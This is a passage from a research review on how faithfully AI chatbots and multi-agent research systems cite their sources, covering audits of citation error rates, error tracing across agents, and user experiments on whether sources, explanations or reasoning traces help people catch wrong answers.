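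| Score | Label | Relation of the page to the claim | Share of pairs | Counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Supported | The page contains the claim | 61.2% | No |
| 4 | Amplified | The page makes a weaker or narrower claim | 7.1% | No |
| 3 | Contradicted | The page argues the opposite | 1.1% | No |
| 2 | Misattributed | The page has related content, but in another context | 6.1% | Yes |
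| 1 | Fabricated | The page doesn't contain the main claim | 24.5% | Yes |

The headline figure, that 30.6% of citations distort their sources, is the sum of the last two rows. "Distort" is misleading, since in most of these cases the judge didn't find the claim on the page at all. The figure also excludes two obvious kinds of distortion, exaggerating a source and reversing it. Seo and colleagues leave these out because a reader who opens the page can still find the claim in some form. Counting every score below 5 as a failure would raise the rate to 38.8%.

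On 200 sample pairs, the judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators 90.5% of the time. But one published example shows a weakness in how it treats calculations. GPT-5 wrote that about 99.4% of people infected with Covid-19 did not die, and cited a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The judge labelled the claim fabricated because the page doesn't contain that percentage. The page does give estimates of 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths, which support the claim because they imply a death rate of 0.6%, but the reader has to do the division. A reasoning trace with the calculation would have helped more here than the link did.

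### Why the two studies disagree

Five models appear in both studies. In the table, the CiteTrace column gives the share of citations that scored 3 or higher.

| Model | Facts match (Onweller and colleagues) | Not a failure (Seo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.7% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.5% | 66.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.2% | 70.0% |
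| GPT-5 Mini | 38.9% | 55.1% |

The CiteTrace figures are 16 to 28 points higher, but the order is nearly the same. Much of the gap probably comes from the scoring rules. The CiteTrace judge looked for the main claim, ignored minor additions and accepted exaggerated claims, while the other judge checked every fact and counted uncertain cases as failures. The tasks also differed, and a long report from many sources leaves more room for error than an answer to one forum question. Nobody has run both judges on the same citations, so it is unknown how much each difference contributes.

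The figures for the two Claude models in CiteTrace may also be too favourable. For most providers, Seo and colleagues took the sentences just before each citation marker as the claim. For Anthropic, they used a field called cited_text, which holds words copied from the source. In their published example from Claude Haiku 4.5, about exercise after donating blood, the claim matches the web page almost word for word. If this happened throughout, the judge was comparing source text with itself. Without Anthropic's citations, the overall failure rate would be about 36%. Claude models also did well in the other study, which took its claims from the text of the reports, so this mistake probably does not fully explain their lead.

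CiteTrace also rated whether each source suited its subject and found 27.1% unsuitable. The page about donating blood came from a fitness company's blog, which the judge considered a poor source for a medical question no matter how accurately the model quoted it. Seo and colleagues report a trade-off between faithful quotation and suitable sources, with Anthropic's models at one end and OpenAI's at the other. If the Anthropic figures are wrong, the trade-off is weaker than it appears.

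A response usually has several citations, so even a modest failure rate affects many readers. Depending on the model, between 36% and 92% of responses contained at least one citation that scored 1 or 2.

### One claim in nine in Google's summaries

In November 2026, news reports stated that about one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries lacked support. The figure comes from *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026). Over 40 days in March and April 2026, the researchers entered 55,393 trending search queries into Google, and 7,583 of them produced an AI summary. The researchers used a language model to split the summaries into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the cited pages. The model classified 7.0% of the claims as missing from the cited pages, 2.7% as contradicted by a cited page, and 1.4% as points on which the cited pages disagreed. Together, these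 are the 11.0% of claims that the researchers call unsupported.

This is far below the failure rates in the other two studies, but the test was easier to pass. Each summary cited a median of eight pages, and a claim passed if at least one supported it and none contradicted it. A link could therefore lead to the wrong page without counting as an error. The judge also accepted claims that the sources supported only in general terms. For example, it passed the statement that the 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 p.m., although the page with that time was about the 2025 ceremony.

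The 11.0% may still be too high, because the researchers didn't collect pages from social media and video sites, which Google often cites. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Two annotators checked 100 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with 98. They also found that the software had missed about one in six facts in a sample of summaries, so those facts were never tested.

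The cited pages supported about 95% of health claims but only 48% of claims in the climate category, where many queries were about the weather. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery explain that Google took temperatures and forecasts from its own data feeds, and that the cited weather pages had changed by the time the crawler reached them hours or days later. The summaries may have been right when Google wrote them.

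### Where errors enter a research pipeline

Many research systems divide the work among several agents, so an unsupported citation in a finished report doesn't show what went wrong. Searchers condense web pages, researchers turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator writes the final report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, August 2026) traced errors through three open-source systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit.

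Their method compares each sentence an agent writes with the material that agent received, and sorts mistakes into four types:

- **Hallucination:** nothing in the input fully supports the sentence.
- **Uncited input:** the sentence depends on input that had no citation.
- **Uncited output:** the input had a citation, but the sentence has none.
- **Insufficient citations:** the sentence has citations, but not all the ones it needs.

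The method traces an unsupported sentence in the final report by checking the orchestrator first. If the orchestrator made a mistake, the method attributes the error to it. If the orchestrator correctly passed on what it received, the method next checks the agent that supplied the material.

| System | Agent | Share of its own sentences with mistakes | Share of errors in the final report |
|---|---|---|---|
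| AI-Q | Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| AI-Q | Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| AI-Q | Searcher, summaries of several pages | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| MS-Agent | Reporter, which drafts chapters | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | 92.5% | 100% |

About 70% of the errors attributed to AI-Q's orchestrator were citation errors, in which the orchestrator's input supported the sentence but the link to the source was missing or incomplete. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small model, made more serious errors. Hallucinations accounted for 95% of them, often a precise statistic attached to a page that didn't contain it.

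The 84.7% partly reflects the order in which the method checks for mistakes. It stops at the first one it finds, so if a researcher invents a sentence and the orchestrator then cites it badly, only the orchestrator's mistake is counted. There may be many such cases, because AI-Q's researcher made mistakes in 70.8% of its sentences. The automatic labels also matched human labels on only 76% of 50 sentences.

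Agents that condensed one page at a time were the most reliable. AI-Q's searcher made mistakes in 3.8% of its extracts from single pages, compared with 62.0% of its summaries of several pages. This fits the explanation of the search-depth result, since facts seem to lose their connection to pages when agents combine sources.

Hirsch and colleagues used these findings to change AI-Q. In one version, they gave the orchestrator extracts from the pages instead of the researcher's notes. In another, they instructed it not to use information without a citation. On 50 queries, the share of claims with adequate citations rose from 64.5% to about 70% in both versions. The standard errors are three to four percentage points, so part of the gain could be due to chance.

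The newest models in these four audits are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Companies have since released others, which may not cite better, given the reversals between versions in the first study.

### Support without use

All of these audits compare texts, so a correct but post-rationalized citation would pass them all. The entailment checks that Abbas and colleagues tried couldn't detect unused sources either. The method of Hirsch and colleagues has the same limit, because it finds text in an agent's input that could have supplied a sentence without removing that text to see whether the sentence changes.

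A failed citation check can provide more evidence about whether the model used the cited page than a successful one. If a fact isn't on the page and doesn't follow from it, the model either misread the page or got the fact elsewhere. In one CiteTrace example, a Grok model gave the number of layers in an image-recognition network and cited an online tutorial. The number is correct, but it comes from a 2016 research paper and isn't in the tutorial. The model may have learned it in training or read it on another page.

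Google's weather summaries are a clearer case because the researchers identify Google's data feed, rather than the cited page, as the source of the numbers. The citation would have passed anyway if the page had still shown the same temperature when the crawler visited it.

### What a lasting record needs

A web address is a poor record of evidence. Depending on the model, between 2% and 16% of the citations in CiteTrace pointed to unreachable pages. In one case, GPT-5 cited the US government's Fifth National Climate Assessment at an address that had gone offline in June 2025. Hirsch and colleagues avoided such problems by checking claims against the documents saved in each system's log instead of revisiting the web.

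The difficulties in these audits suggest what an organization should save for each answer:

- **The claim:** the exact words that the citation is meant to cover, so that an auditor doesn't have to guess from the position of a marker.
- **The span:** the exact words in the source that support the claim, and their position in the document.
- **The source:** a copy of the text as the model received it, with the time. The page in a browser may differ, because systems often shorten pages or extract parts of them.
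- **Other inputs:** everything else the system retrieved, including data feeds and passages it didn't cite.
- **The steps between agents:** the notes each agent received and wrote.
- **The system:** the model version, instructions and settings.

Suppose a hospital's software reports a warfarin dose of 7 mg and cites the admission note, and a doctor later corrects the note to 5 mg. An auditor who has only a link to the note would conclude that the software had misread it. If the system had saved a copy of the note as the software read it and marked the exact span cited, the auditor could see that the software reported the dose correctly. The auditor could also check the software's other saved inputs to see whether the pharmacy list already had a different dose.

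Auditors should also record the reason for each verdict. If they store "contradicted", "absent" and "uncertain" separately, they can apply a different rule later, which isn't possible with the published scores from Onweller and colleagues.

Saving everything has drawbacks. Seo and colleagues published the addresses and the cited passages but withheld the page texts because they couldn't review the terms of use for 231,105 pages, so outsiders can't repeat their judgments on the same text. A hospital can keep full copies internally, but it will have to protect the patient data in them.

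A full log also gives some evidence of whether the system used the page it cited. A citation to a page the system didn't retrieve fails Wallat and colleagues' first condition for a faithful citation. If the system did retrieve the page, an auditor can delete the cited span from the saved prompt and rerun the system to see whether the answer changes, as long as the company still offers that version of the model.

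## Studies of people checking answers with sources or explanations

The audits of deployed systems used software to open every cited page. Ordinary users open far fewer, and they can't use a source to catch a mistake if they don't read it. Several experiments have therefore tested how people use sources and explanations, and whether either helps them notice a wrong answer.

### Explanations that let a person check the answer

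Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps someone decide whether to accept an AI system's answer only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. In their example, the system outputs that it has found a way through a maze and draws the path. A person can follow the line and confirm the answer much faster than they could have solved the maze. If the line goes through a wall, however, they can't conclude that the maze has no solution, because there may be another path.

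Highlighted text does not always let a reader check an answer. Suppose a system says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that names the town. The reader can confirm the answer from that sentence. Now suppose a system labels a film review positive and highlights the opening, which praises the special effects, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. The highlighted words are real and favourable, but a reader would need to see the rest of the review to judge the label.

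The benefit of verification can be large. Suppose a person can always tell whether the system's answer is right, and solves the problem alone when it isn't. If the system's accuracy is *a* and the person's is *h*, their joint accuracy is

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *h*.

Researchers call it complementary performance when a person and a system together do better than either alone. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, the system is right only 10% of the time and the person 80%, and together they reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

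Fok and Weld tabulated 29 earlier comparisons. All five in which they judged that the explanation allowed verification had found complementary performance. Of the other 24, 21 had not, including one in which highlighted words were meant to help people spot toxic comments. The remaining three had found it, but people did as well when shown only the system's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves when the results were already available. Two of the experiments gave people written reasons for answers to multiple-choice questions about long texts. Fok and Weld classed the interactive version as allowing verification and the static version as not, which fits the results but isn't obvious in advance.

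Fok and Weld also argue that for a single decision, whether an explanation is faithful matters less than whether it helps someone check the answer. A post-rationalized citation to a document that names Berlin as Germany's capital is as useful for checking that fact as a faithful one. They limit this argument to people deciding whether to accept an answer, and think explanations of the system's reasoning may be more useful for auditing the system itself.

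### Sources and explanations in the same experiment

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested sources and explanations together. In their main experiment, 308 US adults each answered eight two-choice factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly.

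For each question, participants saw a response from a fictional assistant called Theta. Theta gave its answer alone, with an explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both. Each participant saw each of these four formats once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. They could open the sources, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves.

The table shows the percentage of participants who answered correctly. The last column is the average of the other two.

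| Theta's response | Theta right | Theta wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2 | 21.8 | 44.5 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2 | 17.2 | 47.7 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4 | 31.8 | 52.6 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9 | 23.1 | 51.5 |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong, as expected from Fok and Weld's argument. But participants with sources alone scored 52.6%, which is barely complementary performance because accepting every answer would have scored 50%, and the difference could be due to chance. When Theta was wrong, more than two-thirds of participants with sources alone still answered incorrectly. They were also more confident than those who saw only Theta's wrong answer (5.43 compared with 4.92 on a seven-point scale).

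The best format depends on how often the system is right. Assuming people behaved the same way with a more accurate system, they would give more correct answers with both explanations and sources than with sources alone if the system was right more than about 57% of the time. If it was right 90% of the time, about 74% of their answers would be correct with both and about 69% with sources alone. A user who wants as many correct answers as possible might therefore prefer both, but an auditor trying to catch the system's mistakes would still do better with sources alone.

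An earlier study by Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, also supports using sources. Its 80 participants checked factual claims using retrieved passages or model-written explanations, and they relied too much on the explanations when these were wrong. Explanations that argued both for and against a claim reduced this over-reliance but did not significantly outperform the passages.

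### Why the sources did not help more

In the main experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, and only 45 opened at least one for each of the four questions that had them. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly in 37.0% of cases where they had opened a source, 24.2% where sources were given but they had opened none, and 19.5% where Theta gave no sources.

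These figures don't show how much opening a source helps, because participants chose whether to open one, and more careful people may have both opened more sources and answered better. It is also unclear why people who left the sources unopened did slightly better than those who had none, since neither group read any.

Even people who opened a source got 63% of these questions wrong, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. One reason may be that Theta linked to whole pages. For the question about Brazil, one link led to the country's entry in the CIA's *World Factbook* and another to a page on South America's population. Readers had to find both figures and compare them. Links to the exact passages might have helped more, but the experiment didn't test them.

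Theta's explanations were single paragraphs that ChatGPT wrote to justify an answer the researchers supplied. They were not reasoning traces, so the results don't show how well people would have done with a trace.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it also gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share just under half. When the answer was wrong, participants got 30.3% of questions right if the explanation contradicted itself and 16.7% if it didn't. This also fits Fok and Weld's argument, because a contradiction gives readers something they can check without leaving the page. However, the researchers did not control which explanations contained contradictions, and those three questions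 may have differed from the rest in other ways.

### What readers take a citation to mean

Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. Nine thought its responses gave at least a somewhat faithful account of how it had reached its answers. One participant interpreted a citation causally, as implying "I'm giving you this information because it came from this source".

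In the main experiment, the researchers took Theta's text from ChatGPT and its sources from another product, Perplexity AI, so a participant who assumed that the model had used the sources to write the text would have been wrong. Nothing on the screen would have revealed this, though the sources could still help a participant check an answer. The results therefore concern whether sources help people check whether an answer is supported, not whether people can tell that a model used its sources.

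### Citations, trust and checking

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, also attached sources to answers that were already written. Their 303 participants each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Each participant saw zero, one or five citations per answer. For some participants, these were web pages found by searching Google for the finished answer, and for others they were random pages from earlier participants' questions.

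Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, but their evidence for this is weak. In their statistical model, citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but the effect was 0.27 points smaller when they were random, leaving a gain of about 0.13 points over no citations. They don't test this difference, and with a standard error of about 0.09 on each estimate, it could easily be due to chance. The evidence that relevant citations raised trust is much stronger.

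People also gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they had checked, meaning they had moved the mouse over a citation number, which displayed the web address. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%.

Distrust may have led people to check, and the study doesn't show that what they found lowered their trust. Ding and colleagues used trust to predict checking in their statistical model, following a theory that people monitor what they distrust. They also compared ratings of the three questions before a check with ratings of the three after it, and found no significant fall, even when the citation was random. An odd address may still have lowered someone's rating of that one answer. To find out, researchers would have to assign people at random to open the source or leave it closed. To tell justified distrust from unjustified distrust, they would also need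 to record whether each answer was right, which Ding and colleagues did not do.

A much larger experiment, run in June 2025, found little effect from showing that an answer has sources. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong and came with source icons, a confidence rating, both, or neither. Participants couldn't open the sources because they saw only a screenshot.

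On a five-point scale, participants rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 and wrong ones at 3.63. These ratings did not differ significantly between types of indicator after allowing for the number of comparisons. Source icons produced slightly higher initial trust than a confidence percentage, but not significantly higher than no indicator. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on trust.

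The wrong answer to the physics question shows a limit on what readers can verify. It stated that acceleration equals mass times force and calculated 4 × 2 = 8, when the correct calculation is 4 / 2 = 2. Anyone who remembers Newton's second law could see the mistake. Yet among participants who saw some kind of confidence rating, the gap between ratings of right and wrong answers did not differ detectably across the three topics. The written calculation apparently gave little help to people who didn't already know the rule. Fok and Weld also say that verification depends on what the person knows.

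Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 people who use AI. About 95% said they verified its answers at least some of the time, and reviewing the sources provided was one of the most common ways. People may have checked less often in the experiments partly because the questions were trivia and wrong answers had no consequences. In interviews, some people said they might not open a link when in a hurry. They preferred to see the relevant excerpt beside the answer, which is easier to check than a whole page.

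Not opening a link is riskier in deployed systems than it was in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. The sources in that experiment were mostly accurate, but Seo and colleagues found many unsupported citations in deployed systems.

### Finding errors in a reasoning trace

People can be good at finding errors in a reasoning trace if they have all the information they need to check it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 solve arithmetic problems, logic puzzles and factual questions with accompanying text, and write its solutions in six formats. They kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six, then planted one error in some of the traces, either a wrong calculation or a statement that contradicted the problem or an earlier step.

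Fifty people recruited through university classes tried to find the errors. The table gives the results in percent. A false alarm is a reported error in a trace that had none.

| Format | Located the error | False alarms | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain of thought | 95.5 | 7.7 | 22 |
| A series of smaller problems | 90.5 | 20.8 | 22 |
| One chain chosen by majority vote | 73.2 | 12.5 | 0 |
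| Direct answer | 60.0 | 12.5 | 6 |
| A plan, then its execution | 57.1 | 19.2 | 26 |
| A reusable template, then its application | 52.2 | 17.4 | 14 |

More people preferred the planning format than any other, but they located only 57.1% of its errors. The plain chain of thought did best on both measures. An organization that chose a format based on user preference could therefore make errors harder to find.

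The ranking is less certain than it looks from the figures. Each participant judged each format only once in this part of the study, so 95.5% could be 21 of 22 errors located. The formats also contained different kinds of errors. On the factual questions, the researchers planted errors only in the series of smaller problems and the template. The plain chain of thought had errors only in arithmetic and logic, which may have been easier to check.

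*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), by contrast, tested people who had no way to verify the solution. It reported that reasoning traces and explanations written after the answer made people more likely to accept that answer, whether it was right or wrong.

The two results are compatible if the effect of a trace depends on whether the reader can check its steps. Lim and colleagues gave participants the full problem, asked them to look for errors, and planted mistakes that participants could find on the screen. A reader given a trace about a medical record, but not the record itself, would have much less to check it against. Neither study compared traces against links to sources, so they don't show which would help readers catch more errors. Every trace in the study by Lim and colleagues also led to a correct answer before the researchers altered it, and finding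 a planted mistake is a different task from deciding whether a model's own answer is wrong.

### Detailed evidence for professional researchers

Participants in most of these studies had no special training in checking evidence. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested a more demanding group, 26 scientists and research engineers at NASA. Each edited two drafts written by a language model, one comparing four papers on Mars exploration and the other defending one of those papers against likely criticism. They could question a chatbot about the papers as they worked.

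For one task, the chatbot's answers had ordinary citations, and clicking on a cited sentence brought up the matching source text. For the other, participants used PaperTrail, which splits each answer and the papers into claims and matches the answer's claims with those in the papers. It marks claims in the answer that have no match and lists relevant claims from the papers that the answer left out. Ordinary citations don't show these omissions. In the earlier example of the five clinical studies, PaperTrail's list could alert the reader to findings from the four that the model didn't cite.

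| Measure | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of final text to draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability (average score) | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Trust and usability were significantly lower with PaperTrail, while the differences in editing and confidence could be due to chance. The researchers taking part were more sceptical of the model but kept about as much of its text. More than half of them mentioned the time limit of about 20 minutes per task, and several complained that the system was slow. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint".

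Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured how many words participants changed, not how many errors they found. A participant might correct one crucial number and leave the rest alone, or rewrite a sound paragraph for style. The study therefore can't show whether PaperTrail helped anyone catch mistakes, or whether the lower trust was justified. Some of the warnings may also have been wrong, because a supported statement can appear to have no support if PaperTrail misses the relevant claim in a paper. In a separate test on two published datasets, its method for extracting claims missed 12% of the reference claims in one and 38% in the other.

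The result qualifies Fok and Weld's argument. PaperTrail gave people more detailed evidence but was harder to use, and a check that is possible in principle may still take more time than a person has. Fok and Weld themselves argue that an explanation has to make an answer easier to verify. The study compared two kinds of link, so it doesn't show how either would compare with a reasoning trace.

### Trained auditors

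None of these experiments tested people whose job is to check AI outputs. The NASA participants come closest, but Martin-Boyle and colleagues excluded anyone who already knew the papers well, and expertise in materials science or chemistry is not training in auditing. Martin-Boyle and colleagues mention earlier research on experts who use retrieval-augmented systems, which suggests that showing sources and uncertainty can help these experts spot invented content.

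The results for lay users may not apply to auditors. Auditors can be required to open every source, so the 189 people who never opened one are weak evidence of how auditors would behave. An auditor may also know the subject well enough to notice a wrong formula or an implausible dose. The low success rate among people who did open sources is more worrying, because it suggests that requiring auditors to open every link might not be enough. But those people were answering trivia questions for a small payment, and most spent only a minute or two on each.

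A hospital could test this by giving its own doctors summaries of patient records, with known errors in some of the summaries. It would randomly assign each doctor to receive marked spans, reasoning traces, both or neither. Every doctor would have the full record and the same amount of time. The hospital would then count the errors the doctors missed and the correct statements they rejected. If it also required half of the doctors with marked spans to open every span, it could separate the value of the evidence from doctors' willingness to look at it.
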